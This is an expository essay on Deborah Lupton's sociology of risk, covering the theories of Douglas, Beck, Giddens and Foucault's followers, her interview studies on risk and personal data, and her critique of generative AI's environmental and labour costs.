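# Deborah Lupton's sociology of risk and public perceptions of AI danger

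## Lupton's work on risk and the question it asks

Deborah Lupton is an Australian sociologist at UNSW Sydney who studies how people understand and respond to danger. Her book *Risk*, published in 1999 with new editions in 2013 and 2023, introduces what social theorists have written on the subject. In it, Lupton asks how a society comes to treat some dangers as urgent and others as ordinary, and what happens to the people it associates with them. She sorts the main answers into three theories, which go back to the anthropologist Mary Douglas, the sociologists Ulrich Beck and Anthony Giddens, and the philosopher Michel Foucault. She has also written about digital technology, including generative AI (systems trained on large data sets to produce text, images, code or sound). The questions she developed in her work on AIDS and public health also apply to the current disagreement over how dangerous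 AI is.

### From AIDS to *Risk*

Lupton came to the study of risk through public health. She holds a master's degree in public health and a doctorate in its sociology, according to Healthed's profile *Deborah Lupton*. In the early 1990s she published a series of articles on how Australian newspapers wrote about AIDS. One of them, "From Complacency to Panic", followed the coverage of AIDS and heterosexuals from July 1986 to June 1988. UNSW's *Select Publications* lists several of her books from the same period, including *Moral Threats and Dangerous Desires* (1994), on AIDS in the news media, *The Imperative of Health* (1995), on public health as a way of regulating the body, and *Television, AIDS and Risk* (1997), written with John Tulloch.

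AIDS suited this kind of study because doctors could measure how the virus spread, but transmission rates could not explain the judgements people publicly made about those who had it. Lupton found similar judgements in ordinary health advice, writing that health education separates "those at risk" from "those posing a risk", and harm that comes from outside from harm that people bring on themselves. Lifestyle advice makes avoiding illness a duty to society as well as to oneself.

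In 1999 Lupton widened her subject from health to risk in general, with two books. In the first edition of *Risk*, she asked why risk had become so prominent at that point in history, when risk analysis and risk management were growing into industries. The other was a collection of essays by several scholars, and her introduction sets out the same three theories. *Risk and Everyday Life*, again with Tulloch, followed in 2003.

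The plan of *Risk* has changed little since the 1999 edition, which had eight chapters. The chapters after the three theories cover selfhood and the body, "Otherness" (the treatment of some people as alien and therefore dangerous), and the pleasure some people take in danger. In the second edition, Lupton (2013) added climate change, extreme weather, terrorism and financial crises. By then other scholars had widely adopted her three-way division of the theories.

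The third edition of *Risk* (2023) has a more urgent tone than the earlier ones. In it, Lupton calls for social scientists to make a "re-turn" to risk theory, for two main reasons. First, people now argue constantly over whether a given risk exists, and false information about it spreads quickly online. Second, governments put off decisive action even where nearly everyone agrees that the threat is serious. A new ninth chapter applies this to climate change and COVID-19, and examines the networks of people and organisations that collaborate to discredit the science and manufacture dissent. The third edition therefore addresses more directly than the earlier ones why a society may fail to act on a danger that its own experts have described at length.

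Lupton's most recent book, *Living Futures*, moves from risk to uncertainty about the future more broadly. In *New book out*, Lupton (2026) describes the book as a study of how people imagine and make futures in everyday life and who gets left out of that process, with material from ancient divination to the present.

### The technical question and the social ones

Engineers, insurers and health officials use the word "risk" in a narrower sense than Lupton does. The sociologist Nick Fox sets out their usage in his chapter of *Risk and sociocultural theory* (1999), a collection Lupton edited. He draws on a 1987 British Medical Association guide, which defines a hazard as "a set of circumstances which may cause harmful consequences" and a risk as "the likelihood of its doing so". Fox also adapts a diagram of how to assess risk from a 1995 British government guide. The assessor describes what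 someone intends to do, identifies the hazards, and works out what consequences could follow. The assessor then estimates the magnitude and probability of each consequence. Together these give the estimate of risk, which officials then evaluate and manage.

The simplest way to combine the two estimates is to multiply them:

expected harm = probability of the harm × size of the harm

In an invented example, hospital staff prick themselves on used needles 50 times a year, and one prick in 500 passes on an infection. The expected harm is 50 × 1/500 = 0.1 infections a year, or one every ten years on average. A safer needle that halved the number of pricks would also halve the expected harm, and the hospital could weigh that gain against the needle's price. Nothing in Lupton's work makes this kind of calculation less useful.

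Lupton asks questions that a better estimate of the probability of infection would not answer. She asks why infection from needles, out of the many dangers in a hospital, came to count as a risk that somebody must manage. She asks whether colleagues blame the nurse who catches hepatitis, the manager who bought the needles, or the patient. She also asks which groups people start to call risky, and how those groups live with the label.

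Fox gives an example of how moral judgement can vary independently of the danger. He compares surgeons who operate despite the chance of infection with people who take the drug Ecstasy. Both know of a danger and go ahead for the sake of something they value. Fox argues that observers may well call the surgeon altruistic but are more likely to call the drug user foolhardy. The comparison is looser than he suggests, since he does not compare the size of the two risks, and the surgeon's choice helps a patient, which is a respectable reason for thinking better of it. But the second objection is itself a judgement about what the activity is worth, so it supports the view that people judge a risk partly by who takes it and why.

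The same chapter has some evidence on how people reason about danger in private. Fox collected comments from a website devoted to Ecstasy. One user had read about side effects and other people's bad experiences before deciding. Another knew little about the drug and relied on a boyfriend who had done the research. Fox plausibly treats these as lay risk assessments. But the comments come from people who chose to write on a site about the drug, so they cannot show how common such care is. Anyone who looked into Ecstasy and decided against it was also less likely to post there.

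### Are risks real?

If social judgement largely determines what people treat as a risk, is the underlying danger real? Researchers give two broad answers. Realists hold that risks exist in the world and that people perceive them more or less accurately. Most technical and psychological research takes this view. Social constructionists hold that what counts as a risk depends on social judgement. Constructionism has a moderate form and a strong one, and its critics often have only the strong one in mind. Fox distinguishes the two forms by asking how a risk relates to a hazard, using a discarded hospital needle as an example to test the possible answers.

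Realists hold that the risk maps directly onto the hazard. The needle may carry hepatitis, and a nurse who works near it has some probability of infection. For realists, the sensible response is to measure that probability and reduce it through training, equipment or rules. They know that people differ over how much risk they will accept. The British Medical Association hoped that agreement on how to measure risks would at least narrow the argument. Beck, whom Fox quotes, is less hopeful, and describes safety engineers who find zero risk and insurers who then refuse cover. Fox adds that the realist view has its own moral side, because once a hospital has an approved procedure for avoiding needle injuries, an injured nurse looks like someone who failed to follow it.

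The moderate constructionist, whom Fox calls culturalist, agrees that the needle can infect people. On this view, hazards are natural, and risks are the value-laden judgements people make about them. Fox attributes the position to Douglas, who insisted that "the dangers are only too horribly real" and that her subject was how people turn them into politics. Fox's most telling case comes from a 1988 book on risks to nurses by Rogers and Salvage. After a nurse pricked herself on a needle, her manager made her use a marked cup, saucer and plate, before any HIV test had come back. Both accounts treat the needle and the virus in the same way, but the realist one explains little about the crockery, since sharing cups does not spread HIV. In Lupton's terms, the manager had moved the nurse from "those at risk" to "those posing a risk".

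Judgements of this sort can also make people feel safe. In a study by Thorogood, which Fox cites, patients imagined visiting a dentist who had HIV. They took comfort from gloves, a mask and a sterilising unit, but also from the dentist being "particularly nice", which does not affect the risk of infection.

Fox objects that the culturalist view requires the sociologist to separate the natural part of a danger from the part culture has added, which would mean standing outside culture. John Adams makes a related argument in *Risk and Culture* (2016), rejecting the usual contrast between real and perceived risk. He reasons that risk concerns the future, which exists only in the imagination, and that culture shapes the imagination, so "all risk is perceived". He is right that every estimate of risk is a forecast, but some forecasts are more accurate than others. A hospital that counts its needle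 injuries for ten years will find out whether the nurse or the manager judged the danger more accurately.

Fox himself takes the strong position, which he calls postmodern, that judgements of risk create the hazard. He accepts that the needle exists and may have infected blood on it, but argues that by itself it is an inert object. It becomes a hazard when someone judges that it could pierce a person's skin, that the blood could then pass on a disease, and that this would be bad. This reverses the order in the government diagram, where the assessor first finds the hazard and then estimates the risk. His best argument for the reversal is that no assessor can examine every object in a hospital for every way it might hurt somebody. The assessor has to begin with some idea of what is likely, what is serious and what is absurd, and use it to choose which objects to examine more closely.

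Fox supports this with a conversation from his fieldwork in operating theatres. During an operation, a surgeon, "Mr T", told him that hardly a month went by without a cut from a scalpel or some other instrument, and that he tore a glove about once a week. Mr T supposed the team ought to worry, but said they generally did nothing. In Fox's reading, Mr T rated the risk as low because a higher rating would have restricted how he worked, and with the low rating the hazard "evaporates".

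That seems wrong, or at least badly put. If the patient's blood carries hepatitis, the cut can infect Mr T whatever he thinks about it. Only his reason to take precautions vanished. Fox partly admits this in a note, saying he does not deny that bad things happen. He argues there that whether something is hazardous depends on point of view, since to an executioner electricity is useful because it is deadly. This shows that calling an outcome "harm" involves a value, but not that the power to kill depends on anybody's assessment.

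A second hospital study supports Fox's argument better. Grinyer compared official guidelines on avoiding contact with blood with what staff knew from their work. Needle accidents had happened, and staff doubted that anyone could follow the guidelines in practice. When Grinyer reported some of the accidents, management denied that her data were valid. Fox concludes that groups like these disagree about what counts as a fact, rather than drawing different lessons from the same facts. The group with more authority usually decides which accidents enter the record. A culturalist who took the official list of hazards as given would miss this. The strong position is convincing as a claim about how dangers get onto the list, and it directs attention to harms that nobody with authority has yet agreed to count.

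Not all sociologists have gone as far as Fox. In their 2005 review, *Current Directions in Risk Research*, Taylor-Gooby and Zinn found that constructionism was still important in sociology, but they also saw some movement towards realist accounts. *The ethics of sociocultural risk research*, a journal editorial, connects the tension between constructionism and realism to dilemmas researchers face over informed consent, their power in interpreting what people say, and a study's effect on its participants.

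The difference between the strong and moderate positions also matters for the chapter on denial that Lupton added in 2023. Calling a claim about climate change or COVID-19 "misinformation" implies that the claim is false, and speaking of "denial" implies that there is a real danger to deny. Both words are hard to justify under the strong position. If assessment creates the hazard, then people who assess the virus as harmless face no hazard and are denying nothing. Fox's example of the executioner does not solve this problem, because the executioner and the prisoner agree that the current kills, whereas the parties to a dispute over a virus may not agree that the virus does. The moderate position accommodates both words more easily. Researchers who hold it can treat the deaths as real and then ask who gains from doubt about them, whom the public blames, and why some warnings persuade people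 when others fail. This is an inference from the subject of Lupton's chapter and from Fox's argument, and Lupton does not state it herself.

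## Three explanations of why societies fear some dangers and not others

A moderate constructionist accepts that a danger is real but still has to explain why people single it out from others. Mary Douglas looked for the explanation in how groups hold together, Beck and Giddens in what modern industry does to the societies that depend on it, and Foucault's followers in how governments and experts manage populations.

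### Douglas: blame and the boundaries of a group

The Hima people of Uganda believed that cattle would sicken and die if women came into contact with them. Cattle did sometimes die, but Douglas, who wrote about pollution and taboo in the 1960s, asked what purpose the explanation served. According to Tansey and O'Riordan's *Cultural theory and risk* (1999), the belief helped to keep the roles of men and women apart. The paper's European example is bad water, which was a constant danger in the fourteenth century but became a political matter only when persecutors accused Jews of poisoning the wells. Douglas called this use of danger "forensic". When something goes wrong, people ask whose fault it was, and they tend to settle on an answer that protects their existing way of life.

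Douglas thought that modern talk about risk differs from taboo only in degree. The main change is that people now invoke risk to protect the individual against others, whereas taboos mostly protected the community.

With the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, Douglas applied this to the United States in a 1982 book, also called *Risk and Culture*. They wanted to know why Americans felt less safe in the 1960s and 1970s although they were living longer. They argued that the Vietnam War and Watergate had weakened trust in big government and big industry, and that voluntary environmental groups had formed in opposition to both. Such a group has no authority to assign ranks, so it treats its members as equals, and it constantly risks losing them. On this account, a great danger from outside helps keep them together, and a small chance of nuclear catastrophe unites them more than a local nuisance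 would.

Douglas also developed a more general scheme that uses two dimensions to distinguish four types of social setting. "Group" is how far a person's life is tied to a closed circle of other people. "Grid" is how far rules imposed from outside prescribe what that person may do; a regiment, with its timetable and ranks, is high on grid. The table takes the views of nature for all four types from Tansey and O'Riordan, and the fears for three of them from Fox's chapter in Lupton's 1999 collection. Fox sets the isolated type aside, so its entry under fears is an inference from its view of nature.

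| Type | Grid | Group | What people in it tend to fear | How they see nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist, such as a market | Low | Low | Competitors | Resilient |
| Hierarchical, such as a bureaucracy | High | High | A punishing world outside the organisation | Robust up to a limit, so in need of regulation |
| Egalitarian, such as a protest group or sect | Low | High | Conspiracy outside, treachery within | Fragile |
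| Fatalist, meaning isolated people under others' rules | High | Low | Events that nobody can foresee | Capricious |

The scheme is attractive because researchers can use it to explain why two groups disagree about a danger without calling either irrational. It also applies within a single institution. The anthropologist Steve Rayner studied a hospital where surgeons worked in a competitive, individualist culture and the radiation protection officer worked in a hierarchical one, so they probably worried about different things.

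The scheme has done badly in surveys. Marris and colleagues asked people to rate risks and compared the ratings with each person's scores on the four types. Most of the correlations were very low, and the highest was 0.34. Only 14% of the sample clearly fitted one type. Douglas replied that such surveys treat culture as a trait of individuals, whereas she meant culture to describe settings. Rayner went further and suggested that researchers stop calling people "egalitarians" or "hierarchists", since the same person argues one way at work and another among friends.

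Rayner's version is consistent with the survey results, but Douglas expected people to seek out similar settings in every part of their lives. If they do, more than 14% of survey respondents should fit a clear type. The theory therefore seems more reliable for judging which arguments will succeed in a given organisation than for predicting what any one person fears. It also cannot show that a fear is exaggerated, because an environmental group may need a nuclear threat to keep its members and still be right that the reactor is dangerous.

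### Beck and Giddens: dangers that industry makes

Douglas stressed what modern societies share with earlier ones, but Beck thought something had changed. Taylor-Gooby and Zinn summarise his argument in *Current Directions in Risk Research*. Modern industry produces "goods", such as higher and more secure living standards, along with "bads", such as pollution, radiation and climate change. Politics used to be about who got the goods and is now increasingly about who can avoid the bads. Many of the bads cross borders and affect rich and poor alike, or in Beck's words, "smog is democratic". National governments built their institutions for smaller, more local problems, and those institutions can no longer cope.

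People cannot see radiation or taste most contaminants, so they rely on scientists to tell them about dangers that science helped to create. The scientists disagree with each other, as do the safety engineers and insurers Beck describes. In a passage Fox quotes, Beck concludes that on such issues "no one is an expert, or everyone is an expert".

Beck calls the whole process reflexive modernization, in which modern society has to confront its own effects. In a review of *Risk and Everyday Life*, Eizagirre (2005) distinguishes two stages. Society first runs unintentionally into the side effects of its own success. People may later become aware of what has happened and rebuild their institutions in response. Eizagirre doubts that the stages are so separate, because people interpret a danger as soon as they notice it.

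Giddens paid more attention to individuals. He argued that as secure jobs, lasting marriages and settled communities become less common, people have to plan their own lives and keep revising their plans. They still consult experts, but they choose which ones to trust and may withdraw that trust later. Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, shows how this can happen. After the Chernobyl disaster, government scientists advised the farmers on radioactive contamination but misjudged how it would develop, and the farmers suffered heavy losses as a result. The farmers also noticed that the scientists knew little about local conditions or how sheep behave. They became thoroughly sceptical of the scientists, with good reason on Wynne's evidence.

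Critics have complained that Beck sometimes treats risks as physical facts that force society to change and sometimes as products of how people think. He answered that they are both, which is reasonable and close to the moderate constructionism that Fox attributes to Douglas. The objection about timing is harder to answer. François Ewald and others have shown that governments were already concerned with risk in the nineteenth century, when they developed social insurance. Taylor-Gooby and Zinn suggest that Beck could reply that risk has since become central to the culture, even if it is not new. If so, ordinary people should be preoccupied with the dangers he describes, which researchers can test by asking them.

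### What people said when asked

Tulloch and Lupton interviewed 60 people in Britain and 74 in Australia about risk between 1997 and 2000. The British interviews took place in Oxford, Coventry and Cardiff, and the Australian ones in Sydney and three other parts of New South Wales. According to Ali's (2005) review of their book *Risk and Everyday Life*, the main questions were what "risk" meant to people, how it affected their lives, and which risks most threatened them and their society. People were also asked who caused or was responsible for these risks, and which risks they chose to take or avoid, and why. The interviews covered the environment, transport, leisure, health, money, education, family, work and personal relationships. Tulloch and Lupton wrote up the answers as "risk biographies", accounts of how danger had figured in each person's life.

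The sample was varied but not representative. Lupton and Tulloch (2001) explain in *Border Crossings*, an article on the Australian interviews, that local research assistants recruited people through their own social networks. Of the 74 Australians, 44 had at least some university education.

Some of the results support Beck and Giddens. The interviewees reflected a good deal on the risks in their lives. They used expert advice selectively and sometimes preferred advice from a mother or friend who had been through the same illness. They named their own experience most often as a trustworthy source. Many found work and close relationships insecure, and most thought individuals bore significant responsibility for risk.

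Very few interviewees mentioned environmental dangers, which Beck wrote most about, when listing the risks they felt they had been exposed to. They talked about money, jobs and social divisions. The British worried about crime, traffic and keeping children safe. Australians often raised racism, as an election approached and a new party campaigned on a racist platform. Some interviewees also seemed to face greater risks than others. Rosanna, a retired cleaner of 70, had left poverty in Spain for hard labour in Australia, some of it at an asbestos mine. Eric, an executive officer of 44 who had emigrated from South Africa, said he did not feel at risk from crime because he was so tall.

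It is less clear how much of this counts against Beck. People asked what they have been exposed to will more readily mention a lost job than a contaminant they cannot detect, and Beck's main claim was about what industry produces, whether or not people notice it. Lupton and Tulloch concede that a study centred on the environment would have drawn more stories about it. But they reject the explanation that people kept quiet about the environment because they could not control it. Interviewees had little control over the economy either, yet they complained about it at length and named the people they blamed. The results do seem to refute the idea that large industrial dangers had made class, gender and ethnicity less prominent in people's fears, but they cannot show how common any particular worry was in either country.

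The reviewers had other reservations. Ali admired the book but noted that it ignored North American research on environmental justice, which had already shown that pollution affects some groups more than others. Eizagirre wanted more on the sociologist Scott Lash's idea of "risk cultures" and more on institutions. The limited coverage of institutions seems the more serious problem, since they are central to Beck's theory and interviews about private life show only part of how they work.

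### Governmentality: learning to manage oneself

Ali also notes that interviewees with more education and money often held that people should protect themselves from risk, and not expect others to do it or blame others when they fail. Giddens might see these interviewees as people freed from tradition. Writers in the governmentality perspective would ask how they came to think that way and who benefits from it.

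Their answer starts in the seventeenth century, when European states began to count and classify their populations. Taylor-Gooby and Zinn describe what followed. In the later nineteenth century, friendly societies and building societies encouraged British workers to save and be prudent, which also helped to keep them politically quiet. In the twentieth century, welfare states spread the cost of misfortune through social insurance. More recently, governments have withdrawn some of this support and asked citizens to look after their own careers, training and health.

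An invented health campaign illustrates the method. Statisticians find that people above a certain weight die earlier on average. Officials use this finding to define a category, "overweight", and doctors tell everyone in it that they are at risk. Nobody orders them to diet, but they begin to weigh themselves and to feel guilty when they haven't. If the campaign succeeds, they supervise themselves and regard doing so as their own choice.

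The categories also change how professionals deal with people. Robert Castel (1991), in *From Dangerousness to Risk*, described a shift from judging whether a particular person was dangerous to combining abstract factors that make trouble more likely. Suppose a clinic flags every mother who is under 20, single and poor. She counts as "at risk" before anyone has met her, and she may also count as a risk to her child. Castel argued that this shift left the specialists who see people only carrying out policies that administrators design. Petersen, in *Risk, governance and the new public health*, found the same shift in health promotion. Fage-Butler (2023), in *Risk and Responsibilisation in Public Communication*, examines how official messages about COVID-19 and climate change make the public responsible for dealing with them.

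Critics usually say this perspective explains too much from the top down and makes people look easy to manipulate. Its defenders can answer that Foucault never limited his idea of power to the state, and that some researchers now combine the perspective with close study of how individuals respond.

Australia's vaccination campaign shows why the second part of that answer matters. In the interview *Sociocultural dimensions of health*, Lupton (2023) recalls that governments promised to end lockdowns once enough people had had two doses. She puts eventual uptake at about 95% of those eligible. People also policed one another and saw those who refused as "letting the side down". This much fits the governmentality account well. But the Omicron variant then spread despite the vaccines, and by 2023 far fewer Australians were taking boosters. Lupton attributes this partly to weak promotion and partly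 to disenchantment. People had compared the promise with what happened, as the Cumbrian farmers did.

### What Lupton adds: outsiders, feelings and pleasure

Lupton draws on all three perspectives, but she objects that risk theorists too often describe a person of no particular age, sex, class or origin. She studies how risk becomes part of people's sense of who they are, relying mainly on Douglas's distinction between self and Other. People project danger onto outsiders and feel safer as a result. Lupton disagrees with Beck, who expected this habit to fade because fallout reaches everyone and leaves no outsiders to keep at a distance.

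Lupton found fresh evidence during the pandemic. Australian states closed their borders to one another, and the people she interviewed began to speak of "we in New South Wales" or "we in Western Australia" as more careful or better protected than the rest. News media named and shamed individuals who had driven across a state line without permission. Yet Lupton also credits closing the international border with keeping the virus out for long periods. A boundary can therefore protect and stigmatise people at the same time, so evidence of stigma does not settle whether a government should have drawn it.

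Lupton also adds emotion. Psychologists had already described an "affect heuristic", in which people who feel warmly about something tend to rate its benefits high and its risks low. In *Risk and emotion*, Lupton argues that this leaves the subject under-theorised, because social and cultural processes always shape both the feeling and the risk. She had earlier called the combination an "emotion-risk assemblage" in the conference paper *Beyond the 'Affect Heuristic'* (2012). On this view, a researcher who finds that someone dreads a thing also has to ask where, and from whom, that person learned to dread it.

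Some people deliberately seek danger, which sociologists call "edgework". Mellor and Shilling (2021), in *Edgework, Uncertainty, and Social Character*, note that early studies treated dangerous sports and similar pastimes as an escape from bureaucratic life. In *Risk*, Lupton also considers risk-taking as a way of performing masculinity or femininity. The interviews Lupton conducted with Tulloch suggest that people choose risks well beyond sport. Eric described his early years as a gay man in London, including unprotected sex and drunken petty theft, with obvious enjoyment. Sasha, a translator who had left the Soviet Union and an academic career there, told them that "without those risks you can't move". Obeada, Cronin and Piacentini (2025) propose treating edgework as something people negotiate throughout their lives, which fits Sasha's account better than the earlier focus on dangerous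 pastimes.

### Organised denial

Douglas, Beck and Foucault's followers mostly set out to explain why people come to fear something. In the chapter she added to *Risk* in 2023, Lupton asks the opposite question, why people refuse to fear climate change or COVID-19 despite evidence that they should. Part of her answer is that some organisations deliberately encourage this refusal. In the interview she distinguishes misinformation, which may be an honest mistake, from disinformation, which somebody spreads to mislead. She argues that fossil fuel companies have spent decades casting doubt on climate science to protect their profits, and that those who played down COVID-19 borrowed from the same "playbook" because lockdowns also threatened travel and trade. Musolino, Sommer and Hemmer (2022), in *COVID-19*, likewise examine organisational, rhetorical and ideological links between pandemic misinformation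 and climate denial.

Lupton also suggests that some people who believe conspiracy theories are poor or underemployed people whom governments have failed, and that the theories give them some certainty in a world that seems unfair. Politicians and prominent academics then exploit these believers for votes, fame or sales. She does not think that social media users are trapped in "echo chambers", because many of them seek out opponents, including her, to abuse. In the new chapter, *Risk misinformation and denial*, she treats people, technologies and other agents as acting together to generate the emotions that drive hostility to science.

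Lupton uses all three perspectives in the chapter, though their applications to denial here are inferences. In Douglas's terms, a group that prizes free enterprise may take a warning about emissions as an accusation and defend itself by blaming the scientists. In governmentality terms, refusing a vaccine can be a way of refusing to be managed. Beck's theory fits denial less well, because he hoped that public distrust of experts would lead to more democratic control of industry, whereas in Lupton's account industry exploits that distrust to avoid control.

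Her explanation is weakest in its treatment of the believers. In the interview she says there is "no logic to it whatsoever" and that emotion drives it. This is hard to reconcile with her view that social life shapes everyone's feelings about risk, including those of people who accept the science, and with her observation that many of these believers have real reasons for resentment. Musolino and colleagues are more careful and separate the conspiracy theories from legitimate grievances about pandemic policy. Someone could think a lockdown lasted too long and still accept that the virus kills.

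## Lupton on digital technology and generative AI

Lupton became interested in computers and danger before the arrival of social media, through which much of the misinformation she writes about now spreads. By the early 1990s people were describing harmful programs that spread through shared floppy discs as "viruses" that "infected" computers. Lupton, who had spent several years studying AIDS, wanted to know why they had borrowed the language of disease. Around 2010 she noticed doctors and health promoters using apps and wearable devices to record exercise or check that patients took their medicine, and she began to write about digital health.

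### The digital risk society

In *Digital risk society*, a chapter in a handbook of risk studies, Lupton (2016) applies the sociology of risk to digital technologies. She uses the title phrase for a society in which these technologies identify risks, create them and distribute them unequally.

An online screening test for alcohol and drug use shows how software can identify a risk. Lupton edited a Routledge collection on digitised health that includes a chapter on such a test. The chapter's title quotes a user who "didn't realise my drinking was high risk". As writers in the governmentality perspective would expect, the test had given this person a risk to manage, even though it had not changed how much they drank.

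Other risks are said to come from using the technology. Some are well documented, such as the data breach at Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs, which exposed details its members wanted to keep secret. Others depend more on interpretation. News reports often use words like "addiction" and "toxicity" to describe the effects of digital media, and Lupton objects that this language makes users seem to lack agency.

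American researchers have found that poorer people feel more threatened than richer people by online fraud, harassment and the theft of their financial details. Poorer people are also more exposed to automated decisions about welfare, and a wrong decision harms them more.

For six years the Dutch tax agency used self-learning algorithms to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims. The software identified families as risks, and the agency penalised several thousand of them, often wrongly. The system was also discriminatory. The public learned of it only in 2019.

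A later review of 34 academic papers on digitalisation and risk, published between 2018 and 2023, describes a similar overlap. Its main theme is that risks come in layers. People adopt a digital system to deal with one danger, the system brings dangers of its own, and they respond with more technology. Decentralised electricity networks in Europe, for instance, have become more efficient and robust, but a local failure can now spread further. The other two themes are dehumanisation, as people hand decisions to machines whose workings they cannot inspect, and calls for new ways to govern the technology.

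Lupton gives inequality its own heading, while the review discusses it under several other themes. The review says more about governance, including the worry that nobody controls the digital economy as a whole. But it covers only papers with "risk" in the title, so it was unlikely to find many scholars who were unconcerned about digital technology. It also cannot show whether anyone outside universities shares these concerns.

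### What people in Sydney thought about their data

Lupton had already looked for evidence on that point with the sociologist Mike Michael. *'Depends on Who's Got the Data'* (Lupton and Michael, 2017) reports on six focus groups with a total of 48 people, held in Sydney in late 2014. The groups were about dataveillance, the use of people's digital data to watch them. It had been in the news since mid-2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how national security agencies were monitoring their own citizens. Lupton and Michael gave each group three playful tasks and recorded the conversation, instead of asking about privacy directly.

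In the "Daily Big Data Task", the group drew a timeline of a typical person's day and marked every point where someone might collect data. For the "Digital Profile Card Game", small groups drew cards describing an imaginary person's background, job, tastes and health. They discussed how someone else could have learned these details and might use them. In the "Personal Data Machine", pairs invented one device to collect data about themselves and another for data about other people.

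The timelines showed that participants knew of many sources of data about them, including security cameras, loyalty cards, Sydney's public transport card, gym records, Google and Facebook. They were much vaguer about who was collecting the data and why, and often called the collectors only "they". Some participants talked about government spying, but nobody mentioned Snowden, and few mentioned hacking.

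The card game produced more specific worries. One group, which had a 63-year-old student with a chronic illness, thought that drug companies might target her with advertising or that burglars might learn she was in hospital. Another group had a man with severe depression. A participant said "it depends on who's got the data", because friends who knew about his depression could ring to see how he was, while an employer might hold it against him.

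The participants were enthusiastic about inventing machines. For themselves they designed a sweat analyser to check their diet and an app that would scan a can of Sprite and tell them they had had too much sugar. For other people they designed a microchip to locate a child, a wristband to measure how hard employees were working, a monitor for possibly unfaithful partners, and a scanner that would reveal a date's finances and criminal record. Lupton and Michael note that people who had just called data collection "scary" were now putting themselves in the position of Big Brother.

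This is the study's most striking result, but also the one most affected by the method. The researchers had asked participants for a device to collect data on others, shown them slides of speculative gadgets and encouraged them to be surreal. Someone who invents a partner monitor under those conditions may not want to own one. The inventions are better evidence of how easily people can see the appeal of surveillance when they benefit from it.

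The discussions also changed what participants thought. One woman called the timeline "eye-opening" because she had never considered how many people were collecting data about her. Another said she would not think too badly of data collection unless something bad happened to her as a result. Several felt they had little choice, since a useful app will not work unless the user hands over the data. In *Big Data Seductions and Ambivalences*, an earlier account of the same groups, Lupton and Michael quote a man who thought collection was "just going to happen" and wanted strict controls on access instead. Most of these people had never had a reason to think about the subject for an hour, so they had not weighed up the risks and decided to accept them.

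The sample limits how far these findings apply. One group was a pilot with university students, and a market research company recruited the other five from its panels of volunteers. Of the 48 participants, 35 were aged 35 or under, none was over 55, and 35 had attended university or were still there. Men and women were equally represented, and participants came from varied ethnic backgrounds. Older people and people who depend on benefits might have had quite different worries, and Lupton and Michael do not claim to speak for them.

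The later study *Sharing Is Caring* (2021) provides limited evidence about age. Lupton interviewed 40 Australians who kept records of their own health, spending or habits. Half were over 40, and the oldest was 75. They thought carefully about which friends and relatives should see their data, and few put it online, but most had not considered that companies might pass it on for profit. Inattention to commercial use is therefore not confined to the young, although people who already track themselves are probably less wary than average.

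### The more-than-human approach

Lupton came to think that many writers on dataveillance, including academics, described people as passive victims of the companies that hold their data. In *Thinking With Care About Personal Data Profiling* (2020), she proposes a more-than-human approach, which treats people, technologies, other living things and environments as acting together. The approach draws on feminist theorists such as Karen Barad and Donna Haraway and on Indigenous philosophies that stress people's obligations to land and animals.

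Lupton would call a runner, the watch that records her heart rate and the resulting data an "assemblage". The maker's software turns the readings into a fitness score, the runner goes further the next day to improve it, and the longer run produces more data. Neither the runner nor the watch would have produced the longer run alone, and what each can do depends on the other.

On the more-than-human view, danger depends on the whole combination and changes when the combination does, whereas a realist might look for it in the database and a constructionist in how people judge it. The runner's heart readings may help her doctor find an illness, but they become a threat if an insurer obtains them. The man who said "it depends on who's got the data" made much the same point.

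The approach also widens what a sociologist of risk has to consider. Lupton says she used it much more in the third edition of *Risk* than before. Her discussion of new infectious diseases includes forest clearing and the wild animal trade, which expose people to viruses they would not otherwise encounter. A study of how people perceive COVID-19 could easily omit both.

Lupton tried the approach on personal data by asking 40 Australian adults to imagine their "data persona", a version of themselves built from the traces that devices and sensors record. Over four days, they answered questions on a website about how this persona might help or harm them now, in 10 years and in 20. Most were well informed and not very worried. They liked tailored offers and reminders, found some advertising a nuisance, and described identity theft mainly as something that happened to other people. One woman,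 Jo, said her only real concern was strangers finding out where her children lived or went to school.

Lupton attributes this calm to how the participants thought about themselves. They believed that companies saw only the surface and could not reach their memories, private thoughts and spiritual lives. She does not regard their calm as the resignation that other researchers have found in the United States.

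Her explanation fits what people told her, but their confidence was partly misplaced. A company can harm people without knowing about their inner lives. In the Australian "robo-debt" affair, critics said the government was treating benefit recipients unfairly because its software processed their income and tax data inaccurately. On that account, people suffered because the system had too little information about them. The affair had been widely reported by then, yet few participants mentioned how profiling might hurt already disadvantaged people. Lupton says she was not testing whether their beliefs were accurate, and she acknowledges that they were relatively privileged.

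What researchers tell participants beforehand also affects the results. British researchers who reminded people about Snowden before interviewing them found more concern and resignation. Lupton gave no such reminder because she wanted to see what people would bring up themselves. Her method is better for learning what is already on people's minds, and the British one for learning what they think with the facts in front of them, so neither gives a single correct level of public worry.

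A more general difficulty with the more-than-human approach is that it is harder to say who is responsible for the damage if people, software and data all act together. Lupton does not seem to have this trouble when she writes about generative AI, where she is quite clear about whom she blames.

### Generative AI

In 2024 Lupton and her colleague Ella Butler published a review of how people were applying generative AI to animals, plants, conservation and climate change. Nickels (2024) reports in *New report highlights the environmental benefits and costs of generative AI* that they saw many potential benefits but also pointed to carbon emissions and energy and water use. They wanted closer examination of the commercial interests behind the larger projects. Lupton stressed that benefits and harms would vary with social, geographical and political context.

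Her tone was much harsher two years later. *Visualising Generative AI with Collage* (Lupton, 2026) presents a booklet of her artwork. She took screenshots of phrases about generative AI from academic articles, news reports and activists' writing, and combined them with her photographs and old prints from public archives. She wanted people to notice the language. She writes that "Big AI Tech" corporations are trying to insert their products into as much of social and economic life as they can, for profit, and that their publicity makes the technology sound almost magical.

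Lupton objects to this language mainly because it conceals errors, poor-quality output and the large workforce that processes and checks data, many of whom live in poorer countries and "work for a pittance". The collages on this theme include critics' phrases such as "parasitic computation" and, on privacy, "predatory data".

The booklet covers the environment most fully. Lupton describes huge data centres that consume energy and water, the clearing of land to build them, the mining of minerals for their components, and the electronic waste they leave behind. She thinks users find these effects hard to perceive because AI seems immaterial and its cables and servers are usually out of sight, so she pasted pictures of servers into archival images of landscapes. Beck saw a similar difficulty with radiation, though Lupton here turns to art rather than to scientists.

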